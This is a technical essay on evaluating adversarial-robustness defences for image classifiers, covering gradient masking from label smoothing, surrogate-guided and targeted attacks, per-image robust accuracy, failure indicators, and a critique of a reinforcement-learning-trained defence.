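In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect in a network trained with one-step adversarial training, large random starts and label smoothing. As they raised the smoothing factor from 0 to 0.75, accuracy under 20 steps of PGD rose from 0% to about 75%. When they trained with ten-step attacks instead, most of the false robustness disappeared.

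Saturation is an unlikely explanation. A smoothing factor of 0.75 trains the network to give the true class a probability of only 25%. If it does, the untargeted cross-entropy gradient has a total weight of 0.75, so the problem must be in the logit gradients or in how the loss combines them.

Naseer and colleagues explain it by arguing that smoothed labels always produce weaker gradients during training, but this isn't true in general. If a network is fully confident in the right class, the derivative of the loss with respect to that class's logit is zero for an ordinary label and equals the smoothing factor for a smoothed one.

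Their attack gets help from a second network, the surrogate, which they trained without masking. It pushes the defended network's logits away from their original values and towards the surrogate's logits for the same altered image. The surrogate's output also depends on the image, so the attack follows

∇L = J_dᵀ w + J_hᵀ v

where J_d belongs to the defended network, J_h to the surrogate, and v holds the surrogate's weights. Unlike a target, this adds new gradients. The table compares 50 steps of the guided attack with 100 steps of ordinary PGD, all at 8/255. The "demonstration network" is the one that Naseer and colleagues built, and all the networks used label smoothing.

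| Network | No attack | Cross-entropy | Margin | Guided by surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration network, CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 72.9% | 64.6% | 29.7% |
| Feature Scattering, CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 68.6% | 60.6% | 40.9% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 86.2% | 46.8% | 45.8% | 44.7% |
| Demonstration network, CIFAR-100 | 74.2% | 39.5% | 25.2% | 1.6% |
| Feature Scattering, CIFAR-100 | 74.7% | 42.0% | 24.6% | 1.1% |

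The surrogate makes little difference against the network with ordinary multi-step adversarial training, but it exposes weaknesses in the other four. It isn't always necessary. On Feature Scattering with CIFAR-100, Naseer and colleagues' run of untargeted DLR reduced accuracy to 3.0%. On the CIFAR-10 version, Croce and Hein's targeted DLR attack reduced it to 37.3%, lower than the guided attack did, although it took many more steps. Neither attack used a second network, so Feature Scattering's own gradients still contained enough information for an attack to succeed. A targeted attack can succeed against this kind of masking, but its loss and step size also matter.

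### When one term of the margin dominates

Ma and colleagues explain the effect of label smoothing more specifically. In the margin's gradient, the term ∇z_r raises the runner-up's logit and the term −∇z_y lowers the true class's logit. Label smoothing encourages a network to give all the wrong classes the same score, which tends to make the gradients of their logits small. As a result, −∇z_y dominates where the two terms disagree. Ma and colleagues call this imbalanced gradients.

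A simplified version of their example shows how this defeats an attack. Suppose there are two classes, the input is a single number x between −2 and 2, and the original input is x = 0. The wrong class's logit is −x. The true class's logit is 1 − 3x for x between −0.2 and 0.2, 1.6 for smaller x, and 0.4 for larger x.

At x = 0, the two terms of the gradient are −1 and +3, so the attack moves right. It gets stuck near 0.2, where the true class still leads by 0.6. The adversarial inputs are all on the left, below −1.6. An attack that only raised the other class's logit would move left from the start and succeed.

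A target makes no difference in this example, because there is only one wrong class. Each logit gradient is correct where the attack computes it. The fault is in the weights of −1 and 1, and the attacker can avoid it by choosing weights of 0 and 1.

With ten classes, fixing a target partly helps. The dominant term −∇z_y remains, but some wrong class may have a gradient that is large enough to outweigh it or that points in a similar direction. Ma and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 show how much fixing a target helps. Their attack spends its first 20 steps on one term of the margin, alternating terms between runs, and the remaining 80 on the full margin.

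| Defence | Untargeted cross-entropy | Margin, nine targets | Two-stage, untargeted | Two-stage, nine targets | DLR, nine targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Interpolation | 73.05% | 66.30% | 45.07% | 37.54% | 37.53% |
| Feature Scattering | 69.35% | 43.37% | 42.16% | 36.72% | 37.29% |
| Bilateral Adversarial Training | 61.20% | 57.51% | 39.39% | 37.03% | 38.55% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 48.40% | 39.91% | 34.87% | 35.94% |
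| Ordinary adversarial training | 45.32% | 44.67% | 44.70% | 44.49% | 44.52% |

On the first four defences, the untargeted margin loss gave accuracies within 0.3 points of those for cross-entropy. Adding targets to the margin loss lowered accuracy by 4 to 26 points, but the best attacks lowered it much further, especially on Adversarial Interpolation and Bilateral Adversarial Training. Even the untargeted two-stage attack lowered accuracy more than the targeted margin loss on all four defences.

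The comparison overstates how much separating the two terms achieves, because the attacks also used different step sizes. The two-stage attack starts with steps of 2ε, like the DLR attack, while the margin attack used steps of 0.8/255, and Ma and colleagues found that larger initial steps helped considerably. A better-controlled experiment used 20 steps of PGD with the same step size for every loss. Raising only the runner-up's logit then worked better than the full margin on these four defences and worse on ordinary adversarial training, as the imbalance explanation predicts.

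They also tested label smoothing directly. Under PGD, an undefended network had 0% accuracy without smoothing and 10.86% with it, but under the two-stage attack it had 0% in both cases. On an adversarially trained network, smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15% but slightly lowered accuracy under the two-stage attack, from 44.70% to 44.54%.

### Locating the fault

The formula Jᵀw suggests a simple test for an image on which an untargeted attack has failed:

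1. Choose a wrong class t and compute the gradient of z_t − z_y directly from the logits, without softmax.
2. Predict how much one sign step should raise z_t − z_y. The prediction is the step size multiplied by the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives. Use the attack's real step size.
3. Take the step, run the complete defence and measure the actual rise. If the defence is random, average both the gradient and the measurement over several draws.
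4. Take a random step of the same size for comparison, then repeat the test for other wrong classes and from a nearby random point.

If the gradient is zero, or the actual rise is no greater than a random step produces, the problem is in the network. A rounding step would make the gradient zero, while Hyperprior would probably show a rise no greater than a random step's. The one-step ImageNet network should fail this test at the original image but do better from a random point nearby.

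If the prediction is accurate, the logit gradients are sound at that point, and the attacker should examine the weights. In the earlier saturated example with logits of 20, 2 and 0, a step of 0.1 raises z_a − z_y by 0.2, as predicted. Only the weights caused the attack to fail there, so choosing a target was enough to fix it.

An imbalanced network can also pass this check. In the one-dimensional example, a step of 0.1 from x = 0 raises the margin by exactly the predicted 0.2, although it leads away from every adversarial input. If the attack still fails with every target, the next thing to try is raising z_t alone. If that works, the fault is again in the weights, but in a part that choosing a target does not change.

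## How to test a defence with both kinds of attack

Checking one image can show whether an attack failed because of its loss function or the network's gradients. To judge a whole defence, an evaluator has to run several attacks on many images and work out why their results differ.

### The procedure

1. State the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget. Carlini and colleagues warn that without a threat model, a defence often makes a claim that no experiment could contradict. If the defence claims to prevent every error, the goal is untargeted, and a targeted attack is only a way of searching for errors.
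2. Compute log-probabilities directly from the logits, so that rounding in softmax cannot erase the target's gradient.
3. Before attacking, record the gap between the two largest logits for each image, whether the computed p_y is exactly 1, and how many gradient components are exactly zero. Counting zeros is not enough. With logits of 20, 2 and 0 in the earlier example, no component was zero but the step was useless.
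4. Run the untargeted cross-entropy attack in 32-bit arithmetic, then in 64-bit arithmetic, then in 32-bit arithmetic with the logits divided so that the largest two differ by about 1. Check every adversarial image on the original model at its original precision, because that is the model people would use.
5. Run an untargeted attack on the logit margin and a multi-targeted attack, with the same total number of gradient steps. Otherwise, nine targeted runs may do better only because they took nine times as many steps. Double the number of steps to check that the results have settled.
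6. Add a gradient-free attack, and try images that fool a similar undefended network. Neither uses the defended model's gradients.
7. Raise the budget until no classifier could resist. Under the L-infinity norm, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same grey square. If accuracy stays above the level of guessing, the attack has failed.
8. Run the same attacks on an undefended network of the same design. If that network also seems robust, the attack is probably at fault.
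9. Count an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly before any attack and after all of them.

The goal in the first step depends on who is making the claim. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) note that papers proposing attacks usually report targeted results and papers proposing defences usually report untargeted ones, since each is the stronger claim for that kind of paper. A narrower goal is sometimes right, for example when the designers of a malware detector care only about malicious files that pass as benign.

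For the fifth step, Carlini and colleagues advise using both targeted and untargeted attacks, because lowering the model's confidence in the right class is not exactly equivalent to raising its confidence in another. They list this among checks that matter for only a small fraction of evaluations. Croce and Hein later found that adding targets nearly always helped outside MNIST, which suggests that using both should be routine.

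### Counting images instead of averaging attacks

Suppose an evaluator runs three attacks on five images that the model normally classifies correctly.

| Image | Untargeted | Multi-targeted | Gradient-free | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fooled | Fooled | Fooled | No |
| 2 | Correct | Fooled | Correct | No |
| 3 | Correct | Fooled | Correct | No |
| 4 | Fooled | Correct | Correct | No |
| 5 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Yes |
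| Accuracy | 60% | 40% | 80% | 20% |

An attacker can try all three attacks on each image and keep whichever works, so the model's robust accuracy is at most 20%, even though the strongest single attack leaves 40% and the average over the three is 60%. Adding a weak attack also raises the average, which makes the model look more robust. Without the gradient-free attack, the average would be 50%.

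In symbols, let r_a(x) be 1 if the model still classifies image x correctly after attack a, and 0 otherwise. The right figure is

mean over x of [ min over a of r_a(x) ]

Carlini and colleagues recommend this per-image count, although they say that in practice the strongest single attack often comes very close to it.

The k-winners-take-all defence sets all but the k largest outputs of each layer to zero. Tiny changes to an image alter which outputs are kept, so the network's predictions jump and its gradients are of little use to an attacker. In Croce and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10, the four parts of AutoAttack left accuracies of 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44%. The average is 43%, but only 18.50% of images were still classified correctly under all four attacks. The lowest single accuracy, 20.44%, came from the gradient-free Square Attack. With twice as many queries and ten restarts, Square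 Attack reduced accuracy to 8% on a sample of 500 images.

### Reading disagreements between attacks

A disagreement is easiest to interpret when the two runs differ in only one respect.

| Result | Most likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit arithmetic alone restores the untargeted attack | Rounding spoiled a sound gradient | Use a logit-based loss; a target is optional |
| 64-bit arithmetic fails, but dividing the logits works | Logits too large even for 64 bits, or a poor weighting of the wrong classes | Check the recorded gaps between logits |
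| Only a targeted attack succeeds | Rounding, or an untargeted search that heads for an unreachable class | See which target worked and whether the logit margin failed too |
| The untargeted attack succeeds and the multi-targeted attack fails | An irregular loss, too few restarts per target, or a fault in the targeted code | Spend more steps on restarts and check how the code computes log p_t |
| Gradient-free or transferred images succeed where gradient attacks fail | Faulty logit gradients or a poor step rule | Approximate or average the gradient, and vary the step size |
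| An attack with an unlimited budget fails | A broken attack | Repair it before reporting any result |

If 64-bit arithmetic restores the attack, the 32-bit result was wrong, but the untargeted direction was sound. If the attack still fails, rounding may still be responsible, because the true class's term also rounds to zero in 64-bit arithmetic once the logit gap passes about 37. If the gap is only 5, rounding can't be the explanation, and dividing the logits must have helped by changing the direction of the step.

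If a targeted attack on the runner-up class succeeds where an untargeted one failed, this suggests that rounding stopped the untargeted attack, especially if attacking the logit margin also worked. If the target was a distant class and the margin attack failed with the same number of steps, the untargeted search was probably following the wrong class.

### Warning signs that saturation can pass

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients. The table shows which of them appear when an evaluator runs an untargeted cross-entropy attack on a model so saturated that the computed gradient is zero at every point the attack evaluates.

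| Warning sign | On a fully saturated model |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks do better than iterative ones | Absent, because neither moves the image |
| Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones | Present, unless the black-box attack relies on the same rounded probabilities |
| Attacks with an unlimited budget do not always succeed | Present |
| Random sampling finds adversarial images that gradient attacks miss | Usually absent at small budgets |
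| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | Present |

An evaluator who ran only the first and fourth tests could therefore miss saturation. A black-box comparison was enough to catch it in Neural Level Sets, the saturated CIFAR-10 model. In Croce and Hein's results, untargeted cross-entropy left the model with 79.67% accuracy, while the black-box Square Attack left it with 47.99%.

The tests with larger budgets can also miss saturation that exists only close to the original images. A random start within a large budget may land where the gradient is usable, so the attack succeeds more often as the budget grows, even though its result at the small budget is still wrong. Changing the loss between tests also hides the problem. If an attack using the logit margin succeeds with an unlimited budget, its success does not support a small-budget result from cross-entropy.

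Athalye and colleagues caution that their signs may not cover every case of masking. Carlini and colleagues call their own checklist neither necessary nor sufficient. Some useless defences would probably satisfy every item, while Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the strongest defences at the time, fails at least one.

### Indicators that an attack has failed

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned such warnings into six automatic checks, which flag an attack when:

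- the gradient is exactly zero, or computing it causes an error;
- tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average;
- the attack found an adversarial image but returned a later image that does not fool the model;
- the last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss;
- the image fools the substitute model that the attacker used, but not the real defence;
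- the attack fails with an unlimited budget.

They tried the checks on a distilled MNIST network, using 100 images. Accuracy was 95% under the original attack and 1% under an attack that used the logits. Only the zero-gradient and unlimited-budget checks flagged the original attack. The loss was perfectly stable and had stopped improving, as one would expect if the attack never moved. Where rounding spoils the gradient's direction without making the gradient zero, the unlimited-budget check might be the only one to detect the fault.

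The third check exposed a fault in four popular libraries (CleverHans, Foolbox, ART and Torchattacks). Their PGD code returned the last image of a run even if only an earlier one had fooled the model. On the k-winners-take-all defence, this affected 23% of images. An evaluator with an untargeted goal should save the first image that the model misclassifies as any class, even during a targeted run.

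Pintor and colleagues' results are also a reason to test with more than one loss. Against a defence that detects and rejects adversarial images, the original attack left 77% accuracy because the raw gradients it used were too small to make progress. AutoAttack's APGD left 3% with cross-entropy but 68% with the DLR loss. On another detector, cross-entropy left 2% and DLR left 20%, because the model's scores were nearly equal and so the DLR loss's denominator was close to zero.

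Pintor and colleagues then tested six published robust models, and the unlimited-budget check flagged all of them. They call these evaluations unreliable, but the number of failed attacks is a poor guide to the size of the error. On the model trained with MMA, the attacks failed on two of ten images, fewer than on any of the others. Yet Croce and Hein's targeted attack had lowered that model's accuracy by eight points more than untargeted cross-entropy did. On Carmon and colleagues' model, three or four of the ten attacks failed, but the targeted attack lowered accuracy by only two points more. Ten images are too few for a precise comparison between models.

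*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes the indicators as passive values that hint at a failed evaluation. Pintor and colleagues caution that even if no check flags an attack, a stronger attack may still succeed.

### Fixed test suites and attacks designed for one defence

Tramèr and colleagues doubt that any fixed procedure is enough to test a defence. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, and nearly all of these defences had already been tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. Using techniques other researchers had already published, they substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen. No single strategy would have worked against every defence, and they conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

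Their attacks were usually simpler than the ones the defences had survived. Choosing one target, or several in turn, sometimes made the objective easier to state. They also looked for losses that measure success poorly, because even a perfect search using such a loss could fail. Untargeted cross-entropy has this flaw when there are more than two classes, as the earlier comparison of two altered cat photographs showed.

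*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* argues for testing defences with a fixed suite of attacks. Researchers trying to follow the published guidelines still overestimated robustness, partly because they had to tune their attacks by hand. A suite that needs no tuning gives every model the same test, so the results are comparable and don't depend on the evaluator's skill. Croce and Hein recommend their suite, AutoAttack, as the minimum test for a new defence, but they don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

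According to Pintor and colleagues, AutoAttack now warns users about randomness and zero gradients, and RobustBench flags a model if Square Attack lowers its accuracy further than the gradient attacks do. But *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) still lists the reliability of fixed suites among the contradictions in the literature, because new attacks can reverse a leaderboard's rankings.

The defence "Ensemble everything everywhere" did well under AutoAttack but not under an attack that Zhang and colleagues designed for it. They conclude that anyone proposing a defence should try to cover every possible attack strategy before claiming it is robust. They also recall that adversarial training revived ideas which researchers had wrongly dismissed, so breaking one version of a defence doesn't prove that the idea behind it is worthless.

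A fixed suite of attacks is better for comparing models, and it can refute a false claim with little effort. But it can't confirm that a new kind of defence works, because its attacks were tuned on older defences. A defence paper should therefore report both the result from the fixed suite and the result of its authors' best attempt to break their own method.

### A defence trained by reinforcement learning

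Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by trial and error. The network picked a class, half the time by sampling from its own probabilities and half the time uniformly at random, and received a reward if the class was right. Their threat model assumes an untargeted white-box attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the network.

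The main test was PGD under the L2 norm, run for 250 steps with the CleverHans library and a budget of 7.0. On CIFAR-10, a small network kept 5.00% accuracy under this attack with ordinary training and 55.77% with reinforcement learning. The evaluation also used L-infinity PGD, transfer attacks and AutoAttack, which includes targeted attacks.

Their own results show that the 55.77% is far too high. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so if none changes by more than ε, the L2 size of the change is at most ε · √3,072, or about 55.4ε. In each row of the table below, the L2 attacker may therefore make any change that the L-infinity attacker may make.

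| L-infinity budget | Largest L2 size | Accuracy, L-infinity PGD | L2 budget | Accuracy, L2 PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 49.28% | 1.0 | 70.11% |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 15.76% | 2.0 | 69.05% |
| 16/255 | 3.48 | 4.18% | 3.5 | 65.52% |

At an L2 budget of 3.5, the network's robust accuracy is at most 4.18%, so the L2 attack's estimate was at least 61 points too high. The same limit applies at 7.0, where the attacker can make larger changes.

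Two of the warning signs were also present. Raising the L2 budget from 0.5 to 7.0 lowered accuracy by only 15 points. In the transfer tests, the reinforcement-trained network had 8.29% accuracy on attack images made against the ordinary network, but 48.84% on those made against itself.

The results on undefended networks also cast doubt on the attack. An ordinary ResNet-18 kept 46.08% accuracy at a budget of 7.0, and a pretrained one kept 67.61%. Zou and colleagues suggest that this is because deeper networks learn smoother representations. A failed attack is a more likely explanation, because Carlini and Wagner needed an average L2 change of only 0.17 to fool their undefended CIFAR-10 network.

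Zou and colleagues attribute the gap between the norms to a sign step discarding the gradient information that reinforcement learning disrupts. That may be partly right, but their L2 attack also divides each gradient by its length, so short gradients alone should not stop it. One possible cause is a safeguard against division by zero, which can leave extremely short gradients nearly unscaled and make the steps tiny. Another could be that a few large derivatives dominate an L2 step, whereas a sign step weights all derivatives equally. Successive gradients also tended to point in opposing directions, which suggests that the steps were too long. If the CleverHans code still returned the last image, the attack may also have discarded successful images it found earlier.

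Saturation that only a targeted attack could overcome is an unlikely explanation. In the AutoAttack tests, the untargeted cross-entropy attack had already lowered the reinforcement-trained network's accuracy to 16.71%, and it was 13.73% after the targeted attacks.

The AutoAttack results need some interpretation. Zou and colleagues give the budget as 7.0 without naming the norm. It is unlikely to be L2, because untargeted cross-entropy left the ordinary network with 15.42% and L-infinity PGD at 16/255, a smaller budget in L2 terms, left only 0.29%. All four networks' results resemble those of L-infinity PGD at 8/255, so AutoAttack probably used a budget near that. The columns for successive attacks also look like running totals, which would make the last column the result of the whole suite:

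| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.60% | 3.48% | 3.62% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.96% | 3.04% | 3.10% |
| Ordinary, with adversarial training | 19.55% | 13.95% | 8.08% |
| Reinforcement learning, with adversarial training | 32.41% | 15.14% | 8.94% |

Reinforcement learning alone gives no clear gain on any dataset, and Zou and colleagues accept that it doesn't eliminate adversarial images. They argue that combining it with adversarial training gives two layers of defence. The 13-point gain on CIFAR-10 could be real, but it may come from longer training rather than reinforcement learning. The networks trained with reinforcement learning made 2,000 passes through the data, while the others made 100. If the adversarially trained versions followed the same schedules, the one with reinforcement learning saw twenty times as many adversarial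 images.

The combined network still shows signs of masking. Its accuracy fell to 22.56% on images made on the ordinary adversarially trained network, but only to 46.91% on images made with its own gradients. Its adversarial training used single gradient steps, which can cause masking. Tramèr and colleagues warn that a model won't resist strong attacks if the attack used in training often fails to find adversarial images.

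Zou and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for their networks might reveal more weaknesses. A fair test of the 32.41% figure would start by training an ordinary network for as long as theirs on images from a multi-step attack. The evaluator could then run untargeted and multi-targeted attacks on the logits under both norms, using smaller steps and saving every success. The per-image count could also include the transferred images.
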